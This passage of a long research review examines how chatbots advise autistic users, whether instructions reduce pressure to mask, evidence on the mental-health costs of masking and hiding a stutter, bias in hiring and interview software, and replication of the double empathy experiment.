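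Several participants changed their minds when they read the model's explanation. One had expected condescension and found a reasonable concern for the user's comfort. The advice may have been better than it looked from the figures, but a good reason for staying at home on one evening doesn't justify giving the same answer nearly every time. A user who sees a single, well-explained answer also can't tell that the model would have answered differently if they hadn't mentioned autism.

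Participants also noticed pressure to mask. In one pair of answers, the model praised a user for standing out when it was not told whether the user was autistic, but urged the autistic user to blend in. Mentioning autism can therefore make a chatbot more likely to recommend masking, as well as more likely to recommend staying away.

### Can instructions reduce the pressure to conform?

Many users try to correct a chatbot's defaults by telling it that they are autistic and how they like to communicate. Ishan Gupta and Pavlo Buryi tested whether this helps in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, the paper that proposed the "non-conformity safeguard" described earlier. They put 24 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on behalf of four invented users with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. Some questions asked for planning help or an explanation, and others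 invited the model to recommend masking. In one of these, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal.

The models answered each question in three ways: with no background information, with a profile of the user, and with the profile plus four instructions. One instruction, the safeguard, ruled out advice to mask. The others covered layout, breaking tasks into steps, and acknowledging the user's feelings. Two AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 4 for how far it encouraged masking.

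The profile made almost no difference. Claude's average score went from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.76. With the profile and instructions together, the scores fell to 0.31 and 0.50, which are 44% and 36% below the original scores. Another passage in the paper gives final scores of 0.29 and 0.40, so the true reductions may be closer to half. Gupta and Buryi attribute the drop to the rule against masking, and scores did fall most on questions that invited masking. But they always gave the four instructions together, so they could not separate the effects.

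With the instructions, both models told the employee that the aim was to work out what the boss meant, not to act normal. One added, "That's a them problem, not a you problem." That may be a relief to read, but it doesn't prepare the employee for the next meeting. The useful part of the answer was the offer to turn "read the room" into specific things to look for. No neurodivergent people rated the answers, so the study shows that instructions change what models write, but not that users are better off.

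Haroon and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's judgments changed with the wording of the prompt. They tried stating that one speaker was autistic, instructing GPT-4o to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", or both. With both, the share of cases in which GPT-4o blamed people who took figures of speech literally fell from 76% to 1%. For blunt remarks, it fell only from 77% to 53%. In some responses, the reason given was that the blunt speaker should be gentler because the other person might be autistic and easily discouraged. The added wording reduced blame least for bluntness, which many users want help with in their emails.

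A strict rule against masking might block interview practice. It might also block help with softening blunt emails, the kind of help people described most in Ma and colleagues' study.

### Toward the norm, or away from people

A chatbot can fail an autistic user by treating either their manner or their contact with people as the problem. Suppose someone wants to get to know their colleagues and asks whether to join them for drinks. The chatbot might tell them to go, smile, make eye contact and avoid talking about trains, or it might tell them to stay at home because social events are draining. Neither answer is based on what the person wants. A better answer might suggest going for 45 minutes, or inviting two colleagues to lunch somewhere quiet.

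Instructing a chatbot never to encourage conformity might make it recommend avoiding social events more often, since staying at home is an easy way not to conform. Making it less cautious might lead it to coach people to fit in. Gupta and Buryi measured encouragement to mask but not to withdraw, and Wohn and colleagues did not test any instructions, so neither study can show whether either effect occurs. One experiment could measure both kinds of encouragement by asking a chatbot Wohn and colleagues' questions with and without Gupta and Buryi's rule.

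Wohn and colleagues suggest that users could set how far a chatbot should favour comfort over new opportunities, for example with a slider. They acknowledge that someone asking for help may not know which they need. Their interviewees had simpler ideas that people can try with existing chatbots. One was to ask the same question with and without mentioning autism and compare the answers. Others were to describe particular traits instead of giving the label, and to state the purpose of the question, such as understanding themselves better or getting on more easily with non-autistic people. Most of the 11 interviewees, including some who had strongly criticised the chatbot's answers, said they would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic if they wanted advice about other people.

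## What does hiding a stutter or autistic traits cost?

Critics of social coaches and speech correctors worry about harm even when the tools work. They argue that the tools make people hide their stutter or autistic traits more, that hiding damages their health, and that the damage outweighs what they gain from hiding. If an autistic 15-year-old practises eye contact and small talk with a chatbot every day for a year, the argument holds for her only if she masks her autistic traits more than she otherwise would have, feels worse because of it, and doesn't gain enough at school to make up for it. Researchers have mostly studied whether masking damages health, mainly in autistic adults.

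### What masking involves

For *Putting on My Best Normal* (2017), Hull, Petrides and colleagues asked autistic adults how and why they hide their traits. Respondents described forcing themselves to make eye contact, copying behaviour from television and scripting conversations. They did this to make friends and avoid bullying. They also described exhaustion, and one complained of "constantly having to be something else". Some felt satisfied when hiding their traits went well.

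In *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens* (2025), a young adult called Isa describes giving herself silent instructions during conversations, such as "okay now look away, and now you can look at them again". She had assumed that everyone did this.

Hull and colleagues turned such accounts into the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q), published in 2019. People rate 25 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 25 to 175. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* (2021) describes the questionnaire's three parts. Masking, which the questionnaire uses in a narrow sense, covers things like monitoring one's face to look interested. Compensation covers learned techniques, such as picking up social skills from films. Assimilation covers the strain of fitting in, such as having to force oneself to talk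 to people.

The Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q) measures how hard people say they try to hide their traits, but not whether they succeed. Other researchers estimate success by comparing people's ratings of their own autistic traits with how autistic they seem to a clinician. The two measures are only weakly correlated, so someone can try hard to hide their traits and still be noticed.

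### Do people who mask more feel worse?

On average, autistic people who mask more have worse mental health. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mental Health Outcomes Associated with Camouflaging* (Khudiakova, Russell and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies with about 3,500 autistic participants and calculated correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The last column of the table uses each correlation to estimate how many of the half who mask more are also in the half with worse mental health, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If masking and mental health were unrelated, that share would be 50%.

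| Outcome | Correlation with masking | Plausible range | Heavier maskers in the worse-off half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.45 | 62% |
| Anxiety | 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.33 | 59% |
| Social anxiety | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 | 58% |
| Wellbeing | −0.13 | −0.19 to −0.08 | 54% |

These links are moderate, and many people who mask heavily are not depressed. The results did not clearly differ with participants' average age, the share of women or the share with a formal diagnosis.

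The most serious concern is suicide. Khudiakova and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Cassidy and colleagues surveyed 164 autistic adults in the UK. Those who masked more reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but they were no more likely to have a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, or to injure themselves without suicidal intent. The CAT-Q did not exist yet, so Cassidy and colleagues wrote their own questions about masking and did little to check how well they worked. In a later, larger British survey, people with higher scores for compensation and assimilation also reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. These findings are enough reason to take the risk seriously, although neither study can show that masking was the cause.

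*The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found that assimilation was usually more closely linked to poor mental health than compensation or masking in the narrow sense. Learning to say "sorry to hear that" is closest to compensation, while feeling like an actor in every conversation is assimilation. If only assimilation does harm, an AI coach could teach phrases safely as long as users didn't feel they were performing.

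However, the pattern may come partly from overlap between the questionnaires. Five of the eight assimilation statements are about inner states, and some are about avoiding or forcing social contact, which are also signs of social anxiety. When researchers analysed CAT-Q answers together with a social anxiety questionnaire, three social anxiety questions grouped with the assimilation ones. Hodge and Meltzoff also note that nobody had tested statistically whether assimilation's link was stronger than the others.

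In several studies, non-autistic people who masked more also felt worse, and the difference was sometimes larger than among autistic people. Masking may be bad for people in general, or people who feel bad may mask more.

### Which comes first?

Every study that Khudiakova and colleagues reviewed measured masking and mental health at the same time, so none could show which came first. For example, a boy whose classmates bully him until he is anxious about every conversation might start rehearsing what to say. He would score high for both anxiety and masking on a questionnaire, although his anxiety came first. Autistic teenagers in one interview study said that they masked because they were anxious and that masking made them more anxious.

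A third factor could also cause both masking and poor mental health. One candidate is stigma, which was more closely related to people's mental health than masking was in one study that Khudiakova and colleagues cite. Another is a general tendency towards negative feelings. In *The relationship between camouflaging and mental health*, a Dutch study, people with this tendency scored higher on both masking and mental health problems, perhaps because they rated everything about their lives more harshly. This can't easily explain the whole link, though, because people who masked more also had more psychiatric conditions according to a clinical interview.

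To find out whether masking or poor mental health comes first, researchers have to follow people over time. Van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, gave 332 autistic adults in the Netherlands the same questionnaires twice, about two years apart. Those who masked more had worse mental health at the start, as in earlier studies. But over the two years their mental health improved slightly, while that of people who masked less got slightly worse. This effect explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. Mental health at the start did not predict any change in overall masking.

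This is evidence against the idea that masking steadily wears people down, but the study has limits. The participants were 52 years old on average, and most had been diagnosed in middle age. If masking does its damage in adolescence, the harm would have happened long before the study began. Most people filled in the first questionnaire before the first Covid lockdown and the second during the pandemic, when those who mask heavily may have had less need to hide their autistic traits because they spent less time at offices and parties. A study of teenagers who are just learning to mask would be more relevant to AI coaches.

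Lundin Remnélius, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) studied 70 pairs of Swedish twins, 42 of them identical, in *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?* Within the identical pairs, the twin who masked more reported a lower quality of life. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so neither can explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that masking itself does harm, but a lower quality of life could also lead people to mask more, or an event that affected only one twin could cause both. For example, if classmates bullied only one twin, that twin might both mask more and enjoy life less. Only 22 of the 140 twins were autistic.

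A second study from the same Swedish twin project, *The impact of camouflaging autistic traits on psychological and physiological stress* (Conde-Pumpido Zubizarreta, Isaksson and colleagues, 2025), measured the stress hormone cortisol in the hair of 315 twins, which reflects roughly the previous five months. People who masked more had more cortisol. But the link disappeared when the researchers compared twins within pairs, which suggests that genes or family life explained it. Among autistic pairs and adult pairs, the twin who masked more had less cortisol. That could mean less stress, although prolonged stress can also push cortisol below normal. This study measured how well people hid their autistic traits, using the gap between questionnaire and clinician ratings, while the quality-of-life study measured how hard they tried, so the effort of masking may be more harmful than masking successfully.

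*Masking, social context and perceived stress in autistic adults* (Scheeren, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2025) followed 87 autistic adults, who reported by phone several times a day for up to 28 days how stressed they were and whether they had been able to be completely themselves in the previous four hours. They masked most around non-autistic people and felt more stressed in the periods when they masked more. People who masked more overall were also more stressed overall. But according to Hodge and Meltzoff's summary, masking more than usual in one period did not predict more stress four hours later. Masking may also not have caused the stress, since a bad day at work could make someone feel both stressed and unlike themselves.

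Together, these studies make it likely that masking is tiring and stressful while people are doing it. Whether it makes them depressed or anxious years later is still unknown, and the only long-term study found no sign of it in older adults.

### Hiding a stutter

People who stutter describe similar harms. They also say less or change what they say, which is easier for others to observe. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* (2025), people who stutter discussed giving evidence as witnesses. Many worried so much about how they sounded that they paid less attention to what they were saying. Some gave shorter answers to avoid stuttering. Ruby, aged 32, often replaced words she could not get out, but found that "the essence of the story is lost most of the times". A witness who says "a car" because "a Peugeot" is hard to start may leave out the detail that identifies a suspect.

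Adults who pass as fluent can miss out on support, just as students can. *'Satan is holding your tongue back'* describes its author's internship at a science council in Cape Town. He could sometimes pass as fluent, so he had to do the same speaking tasks as the other interns. Colleagues told him to pull himself together, since he could joke without stuttering. He then worked even harder to pass, and each success gave them more reason to think he could be fluent if he tried. Autistic people face a similar problem when masking delays their diagnosis, and with it any support.

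*School‐Age Differences in Reasonable Accommodations for Students Who Stutter* reports that about half of adolescents who stutter meet the criteria for social anxiety disorder, which makes them much more likely to refuse school. Hiding a stutter could contribute to the anxiety by preventing a student from learning that a listener would have been patient. But the anxiety could just as easily come first, or other children's reactions could cause both the anxiety and the hiding.

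Those reactions start early. *What's Love Got to Do With It?* (2025), an essay on stuttering and relationships, cites research in which children as young as four preferred playmates who did not stutter. Drawing on work by Constantino and colleagues, among others, the essay describes hiding a stutter as protection from stigma and discrimination. If that is right, a therapist who tells a client to stop hiding is asking them to give up some protection, and should consider what will replace it.

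One alternative to hiding a stutter may be telling people about it. *Acknowledging a Stutter Affects the Impression One Makes in a Job Interview* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which interviewers thought better of candidates who openly mentioned their obesity or wheelchair than of those who didn't. It warns against assuming the same is true of a stutter.

Fluency apps train people who stutter to monitor their speech, which is the effort that people who mask complain about. A speech corrector does that work for them, so they might swap fewer words to avoid stuttering and speak more freely. But it could also preserve the fear of discovery. Autistic people who mask report worrying that others will find out, and someone whose colleagues have only heard their corrected voice may dread the first meeting without the software.

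### What hiding gains

Autistic people also mask because it helps them socially. In *Camouflaging in an everyday social context* (Cook, Crane and colleagues, 2021), 17 autistic adults watched a video of themselves talking to a stranger and explained what they had been doing. They said that masking helped them to socialise and be valued, but also led to fatigue, anxiety and difficulties in friendships. *Understanding the Reasons, Contexts and Costs of Camouflaging for Autistic Adults* (Cage and Troxell-Whitman, 2019) surveyed 262 people and found that women were more likely than men to mask for practical reasons such as getting by at work. People who masked everywhere had poorer mental health, but so did those who masked in some places and not others. Having a place to drop the mask may therefore not be enough to protect mental health.

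Autistic people can also be harmed when they refuse to mask. Interviewees in *Experiencing Independence* (2025) said that people call them rude, and may mistreat them, when they avoid hugs or small talk. Khudiakova and colleagues point out that for autistic people who are not white, looking or acting unusual in public can lead to violence, so masking may protect their lives, a benefit that mental health questionnaires don't measure.

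Hardly any researchers have measured both the gains and the losses from masking in the same people. Of the 23 studies that Khudiakova and colleagues reviewed, only one, a 2021 dissertation by Park, included an outcome other than health. Among 148 autistic adults in the United States, those who masked more had more mental health problems but also achieved more at work and in education. Masking may have helped them achieve more, or demanding jobs may require more masking.

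Field et al. (2024), in *A meta-ethnography of autistic people's experiences of social camouflaging*, combined 13 qualitative studies and found that the strategies that seemed most successful also seemed to take a greater toll, because they required constant self-monitoring or had become automatic. The benefit may therefore be hard to separate from the toll, and people have to decide for themselves whether camouflaging is worth it. An autistic adviser to van der Putten and colleagues, who had stopped telling people about the diagnosis, wrote that the toll was high but that "this balancing act gives me enough". That judgment depends on how others treat the person, so a new job or a kinder manager could change it.

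### Does training teach people to hide?

The argument against AI coaches also requires that training increases masking, and this claim has the least evidence. Hodge and Meltzoff cite one relevant study, of adults in the United States. Those who had been through ABA, the reward-based therapy, masked no more than those who had not. One comparison can't settle the question. Children who get ABA may already have more noticeable traits, which could make them less able to mask as adults. That could hide an effect of the therapy.

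Most of the argument about whether training harms autistic people has been about trauma. In 2018 Henny Kupferstein published a survey of 243 autistic adults and 217 caregivers. Kupferstein reported that 46% of those exposed to ABA met the threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder, a higher rate than among people who had received other interventions. Critics of ABA have cited the figure widely.

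The survey can't support a figure that precise. According to *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, Kupferstein recruited at least half of the respondents by email through a research registry. Others came through social media and support groups, where people with bad experiences may be more likely to respond. Kupferstein accepted self-diagnosed autism and did not collect diagnostic reports. The 26 questions were written for this survey and are not a clinical instrument, so a high score is not a diagnosis of PTSD. The survey also could not show whether the therapy, bullying at school or something else caused the symptoms.

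Even the number of people the percentage represents is unclear. *The Assessment and Treatment of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Autistic People*, a systematic review, gives it as 212, which is 46% of all 460 respondents, some of whom had never had ABA. The review also lists a second paper by Kupferstein, with the same number of respondents, which puts the rate of post-traumatic symptoms at 42%.

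*Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (2021) points out that Kupferstein designed the questionnaire, but also says that researchers should take all claims of abuse seriously. They should, because a flawed survey is not evidence that a therapy is safe. *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children* cites interview studies in which some people describe ABA as traumatic. Most practitioners have abandoned the electric shocks and hitting that early practitioners used, but autistic people also report distress when therapists block activities they enjoy or expose them to unpleasant sensations.

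Other critics object to the emphasis on obedience. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes an autistic writer, Sparrow, who recalls crying again and again under pressure, feeling "zero sense of personal power", and learning that only complying would make it stop.

Therapists also try to reduce stimming, the repetitive movements or sounds that many autistic people use to calm down or concentrate. In *'If I don't Do It, I'm Out of Rhythm'*, adults look back on such therapies, some positively and others negatively. The title comes from a participant who could not focus as well without the movement. A child who learns to sit still may look more attentive while taking in less.

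If obedience causes the harm, whether the user can stop using an AI tool matters more than whether the teacher is a machine. An adult can close a chatbot coach, which removes much of the coercion that Sparrow describes, but a four-year-old whose therapist uses a robot has less choice.

### The harms that trials don't record

Much of this argument remains unsettled because most trials of autism therapies didn't record harm. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* (2025) describes a review of 289 reports on early intervention, of which only 10% mentioned adverse events (harmful effects that occur during a trial). Only eight explained how the researchers had looked for them. When a paper doesn't mention harm, it may be that nobody was harmed or that the researchers didn't check. The same article cites work by Bottema-Beutel and colleagues, who found that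 autism researchers often stand to gain from positive results and rarely disclose it. Someone who developed a therapy, or earns money by providing it, has less reason to look for harm.

Researchers who test digital tools do little better at reporting harm. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (2026) reviewed 37 studies of tools for young people and found that only eight reported on adverse events. In one of these, 4 of 80 teenagers said their anxiety was worse after the programme. The average worsening was slight, but the researchers learned of it only because they asked.

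Trials can check for distress without much difficulty. In *Using music to assist language learning in autistic children*, a trial with children who spoke little, researchers added a category for "unintended effects", which included distress beyond what was usual for the child, and relied on parents to recognise it. Three sessions ended early because a child became distressed. A trial that recorded only serious medical events would have missed this.

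### A trial that could test the argument

The weakest step in the argument about AI tools is the claim that they increase masking, because none of the trials of glasses, robots or chatbot coaches described earlier measured it. Researchers need to find out whether a coach increases masking before they ask whether it makes people depressed.

The size of the possible harm explains why small trials are unlikely to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people:

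People per group = 15.7 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

If a coach increased masking by half a standard deviation, and the 0.36 correlation between masking and depression were entirely causal, depression would rise by 0.18 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.36). A trial would need about 485 people per group to detect that. The Noora trial had 15 per group, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. Even if the critics are completely right about masking, the harm from a single coach would probably be too small for most existing trials to detect, but it would still matter if millions of people used one.

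Detecting the increase in masking itself would take only about 63 people per group. That is feasible, because the Dutch trial in *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version* recruited 106 autistic adolescents to compare two group programmes. One taught social skills, and the other gave the same kind of attention while teaching organisation and independence. Researchers could do the same with chatbots by randomly assigning volunteers to a social coach or an equally engaging study-skills coach for three months.

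The researchers would give everyone the CAT-Q before and after, and report its three parts separately. A person who practises replies with a chatbot will almost automatically agree that they have spent time learning social skills, so a higher compensation score would not show harm. A higher assimilation score would be more worrying. Short questions by phone, like those Scheeren and colleagues used, could show whether conversations had become more tiring. The researchers would ask every participant about distress, friendships, and work or school, to see gains and losses in the same people. A follow-up a year later would show whether those whose masking had increased went on to feel worse.

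A trial for stuttering could compare a fluency app with a therapy that does not aim at fluency, such as the *CARE Model of Treatment for stuttering*. Researchers could show participants a short film, record them describing it to a stranger, and count the stutters. They would then play back the recording and ask participants which words they had avoided. A participant who stuttered less but left out half the plot would have become better at hiding the stutter.

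## Where does the pressure to conform come from, and can it be reduced at its source?

People who hide a stutter or autistic traits usually do so because they expect worse treatment if they don't. Experiments on first impressions, and data on jobs and pay, show that this expectation is often correct. Researchers who try to change how other people judge these traits have had some success in changing questionnaire answers, but they have rarely checked how participants treat a real colleague or classmate.

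### What strangers decide in ten seconds

In *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (2017), Sasson, Faso and colleagues asked 214 students to judge 40 adults, half of them autistic, who had each recorded a mock audition for a reality show. The researchers turned the first ten seconds of each recording into five versions: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image and a written transcript. Each student judged all 40 people in the same version, and nobody mentioned autism to the students.

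The autistic adults scored 1.46 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, and the others scored 1.76. The students found the autistic adults more awkward and less likeable, and were less willing to talk to or spend time with them. The students did not find them reliably less intelligent or trustworthy. The gap appeared even when students saw only a still image, but there was no clear gap when they read only the transcript.

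In another of the team's experiments, 37 students judged ten photographs of each person, and their opinions of the person had not improved by the tenth. Adults and teenagers also gave autistic boys lower ratings after watching clips of two to four seconds.

These results raise doubts about the training tools described earlier. A chatbot that teaches sympathetic replies addresses what a person says, but the students reacted to how people looked and sounded. Training eye contact might not help much either. May, Whelpley and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *How Long Does it Last?* that observers respond to an autistic person's overall manner, not to one behaviour that a coach could correct.

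Later studies disagree about whether what autistic people say affects how others judge them. The University of Vermont's *Seeing is Disliking* summarises an experiment in which people who watched mock job interviews rated the autistic candidates lower, while people who read the transcripts rated them higher. But in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, employers who read transcripts still gave autistic candidates lower scores for confidence, communication and likeability. And *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* describes research in which children aged six to nine were less keen to befriend autistic children even when they had only read a transcript.

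The interview task may explain part of the difference. In the interviews where autistic candidates did well on paper, they gave a prepared speech about why they suited their dream job. In the interviews that employers read, they had to answer questions, which involves guessing what the interviewer wants to hear. Clearer questions improved employers' impressions of both autistic and non-autistic candidates, but a gap remained.

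Autistic people can react this way too. In *The influence of interpersonal synchrony and autism on impressions of dyadic interactions*, autistic observers, like non-autistic ones, rated autistic people lower on half of the character traits. But a person's being autistic had less effect on whether autistic observers wanted to spend time with them, so someone can notice that a person seems awkward without wanting to avoid them.

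### What a stutter costs at work

*Stuttering and labor market outcomes in the United States* (Gerlach, Totty and colleagues, 2018) used a survey that followed 13,564 Americans for 14 years, including 261 who said they stuttered. After adjustment for demographic differences and other health conditions, people who stuttered earned over $7,000 less than people who didn't. Women who stuttered were also 23% more likely than other women to be underemployed, for example in a job below their qualifications.

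The researchers then calculated how much of the gap came from measurable differences such as education, occupation and hours worked. These accounted for most of the gap among men but little of it among women. The unexplained part may reflect discrimination or something the survey did not measure. The explained part may also reflect discrimination. If teachers steer a boy who stutters away from university, his lower pay is counted as an effect of education.

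UF Health's *Study*, a news release about later research by Molly Jacobs and colleagues, suggests that this happens early. In their late teens and early twenties, people who stutter were less likely to expect to go to college or earn a middle-class income. By their late thirties and early forties, they did earn less and were less likely to have a degree. Jacobs suggests that they may choose, or be pushed towards, jobs that involve little talking, which often pay less. Her team used the same survey as Gerlach and colleagues, so its results do not independently confirm the earnings gap.

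Experiments come closer than surveys to showing what an employer was thinking. Research described in Binghamton University's *Binghamton researchers explore how stuttering bias affects career advice* (2025) found that people were less likely to recommend someone who stutters for a job they believed needed strong communication skills. They seem to treat fluency as a measure of communication skill. Yet in an experiment cited in *CARE Model of Treatment for stuttering*, listeners found the same amount of stuttering much less distracting when the presenter communicated well in other ways.

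Telling the interviewer about a stutter may also help. For *Acknowledging a Stutter Affects the Impression One Makes in a Job Interview*, Jennifer Perez and colleagues trained two actors to perform an interview fluently, with a stutter, and with a stutter that they mentioned at the start ("Just to let you know I have a stutter"). Each of the 53 students in the analysis watched one fluent applicant and one who stuttered, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer each the job.

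| Condition | Fluent applicant | Applicant who stutters |
|---|---|---|
| Stutter not mentioned | 5.66 | 4.38 |
| Stutter mentioned at the start | 4.80 | 4.67 |

The gap almost disappeared when the applicant mentioned the stutter, but mostly because the fluent applicant's score fell by 0.86. The score of the applicant who stuttered rose by only 0.29. On the question about the impression the applicant made, the applicant who stuttered improved more, from 4.38 to 5.50. Different students took part in each condition, so some of the change may be chance. It is reasonable to conclude that acknowledging a stutter in one sentence improves the impression someone makes, but not yet that it gets them hired.

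Disclosing a disability before the interview may hurt an applicant's chances. In a field experiment with 1,509 job applications, employers discriminated against people who disclosed a disability on their résumés. A recruiter who reads "I stutter" has only the label to judge, while an interviewer can weigh the stutter against the rest of the conversation.

### When software does the interviewing

Some employers use software to score recorded video or voice interviews. Software trained on human interviewers' judgments can learn their prejudices and apply them to every applicant. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, cite research on how such systems may mistake an autistic candidate's lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. They also cite a study that found bias in how GPT-4 judged résumés that mentioned disabilities, including autism.

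*Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) warns that voice screening may reject or misinterpret people with unusual speech. Neither paper identifies a candidate whom software rejected for a stutter or an averted gaze. Such rejections may still have happened, because candidates rarely see their scores and companies have little reason to publish them.

The best-known cases involve HireVue, a US interview software company that announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' facial expressions. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning for a HireVue interview, did not get it, and was later told to practise active listening. HireVue denies the allegations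 and says Intuit did not use its AI scoring in that interview. The dispute is about hearing rather than stuttering, but it shows how hard it is for candidates to find out what role the software played.

The evidence is much better for one component of these systems, speech recognition. As described earlier, Apple's recogniser got 13.6% of words wrong for people with moderate stutters. At that rate, the transcript of a 150-word interview answer would contain about 20 errors. Newer recognisers do better, but a program that scores the transcript might still mark a candidate down for the recogniser's mistakes. Even with a perfect transcript, someone who blocks for 20 seconds in a two-minute answer has less time to make their case.

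Scoring only the words could therefore help autistic candidates, if the results with interview transcripts hold up, because it would hide the face and voice that put observers off. But it could hurt people who stutter unless the speech recogniser handles their speech well and the system allows extra time.

Some people who stutter see automated interviews as an opportunity. The Stuttering Foundation mentions Jahanzaib Ansari, who has struggled with stuttering and runs Knockri, a company whose AI evaluates job candidates. Ansari says that how he speaks "has no correlation" with how well he can do a particular job. He may well be right, but the promise of unbiased scores is marketing until someone tests it. One test would be to have the same people give the same answers fluently and with a stutter, then compare their scores.

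Developers may unintentionally build a preference for non-autistic behaviour into their products. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who make human-like chatbots, robots and similar systems. Nearly all had overlooked what their products might teach users and other developers about how people are supposed to communicate.

### Does information get lost between autistic and non-autistic people?

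If autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, as Milton's double empathy problem proposes, training only the autistic person addresses half the problem. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested Milton's proposal in 2020 with a version of the game Telephone, in which one person hears a story and retells it to the next, and so on. They counted how many details survived each retelling. Some chains contained only autistic people, some only non-autistic people, and some alternated between the two.

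Chains of autistic people did as well as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster. This result became one of the most important pieces of evidence for the double empathy problem, but the study had only 72 participants, with three chains of each kind.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people and published their hypotheses and methods in advance. They added a factual passage and, in a third of the chains, did not tell participants who was autistic. They expected to replicate the earlier result but did not.

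| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 311 |
| Sites | One | Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas |
| People in each chain | 8 | 6 |
| Autistic compared with non-autistic chains | Equally accurate | No overall difference |
| Mixed chains | Lost details faster | No difference from the others |
| Rapport | Higher in chains of one kind than in mixed chains | Highest in non-autistic chains, with autistic and mixed chains about equal |

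The data favoured the model with no difference between the kinds of chain by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. This is evidence against a large difference, not just a failure to find one. Autistic chains did lose details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains, but the researchers had not predicted this and the effect was small.

The results for rapport (how well people felt they got on) do not fit the theory neatly either. Storytellers rated rapport 33 to 36 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 500, in non-autistic chains than in autistic or mixed ones. If rapport depended on matching, the autistic chains should also have scored higher than the mixed ones. Crompton and colleagues' conclusion that autistic and non-autistic people establish similar levels of rapport within their own group is therefore more favourable to the theory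 than their data are.

The researchers suggest several reasons why the results changed. The new participants varied more in age, gender and background, so other differences between partners may have hidden the effect of autism. The new participants were also younger, and younger autistic people may mask more, which could have made the mixed chains go more smoothly. The researchers did not measure masking, so they can't test this. The simplest explanation is that the 2020 result came from too few chains.

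One finding held up in a larger and more varied sample, where autistic people again passed on information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people are generally poor communicators. The larger study also makes it less likely that non-autistic listeners can't follow autistic speakers, at least when one person retells a passage. Real conversation requires people to interrupt, hint and guess, and a breakdown there would not show up in this experiment. Participants spoke fluently and had above-average IQs, so the result may not apply to autistic people with learning disabilities.

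De Marchena and colleagues cite other research that supports the theory, in which mutual gaze and small signals of interest such as "mm-hm" went with better rapport between non-autistic people but worse rapport between autistic people. A child who learns from smart glasses to look at faces more may therefore get on better with non-autistic classmates but worse with an autistic friend.

People are also not automatically good at reading others like themselves. In one study described in *Do you feel me?*, non-autistic observers had more trouble recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than in photographs of non-autistic people, but autistic observers had just as much trouble with the autistic faces. The misunderstanding is probably mutual, but less symmetrical than the theory's name suggests.

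### Telling people, and teaching them

Telling non-autistic people that someone is autistic often improves their opinion of that person. In *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews*, May and colleagues showed people a video of one of 14 autistic candidates. Some viewers knew nothing about the diagnosis, some knew that the candidate was autistic, and some also read a short explanation of autistic communication. They found that knowing the diagnosis raised the candidates' ratings, but adding the explanation did not raise them further.

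Disclosing autism to an employer is risky and may not help. May and colleagues cite a survey in which autistic adults who had told their employers were more than three times as likely to have a job. But people without a job have no employer to tell, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. In another survey they cite, only a third of the people who had told their supervisors thought it had helped.

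May and colleagues tested whether longer training has a larger effect. Their 301 participants watched two 14-minute videos in which autistic adults described their experiences and corrected common myths. Two weeks later, or two months later for the student participants, they watched mock job interviews with 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic candidates, and were aware of which candidates were autistic. They still found the autistic candidates more awkward, but were as willing to hire them as the non-autistic candidates.

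An earlier group who saw the same interviews without training or diagnoses was less willing to hire the autistic candidates. Two months is also a long time for an effect of this kind to last. But every participant in the new study had the training and knew the diagnoses, so the study can't show which of these made the difference. Participants may also have guessed its purpose. After half an hour of videos against prejudice, they would know which answer about a candidate labelled autistic looked fair, and they could give it freely because nobody would actually be hired.

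In a study described in *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners*, Jones and colleagues tested whether training changes more than people's polite answers. Some participants watched a training video on accepting autistic people, while others had general mental health training or none. The first group reported less stigma and more interest in meeting autistic people. But the groups did not differ on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link autism with pleasant or unpleasant ideas. Such tests poorly predict what an individual will do, but the result suggests that the training changed people's considered opinions more than their immediate reactions.

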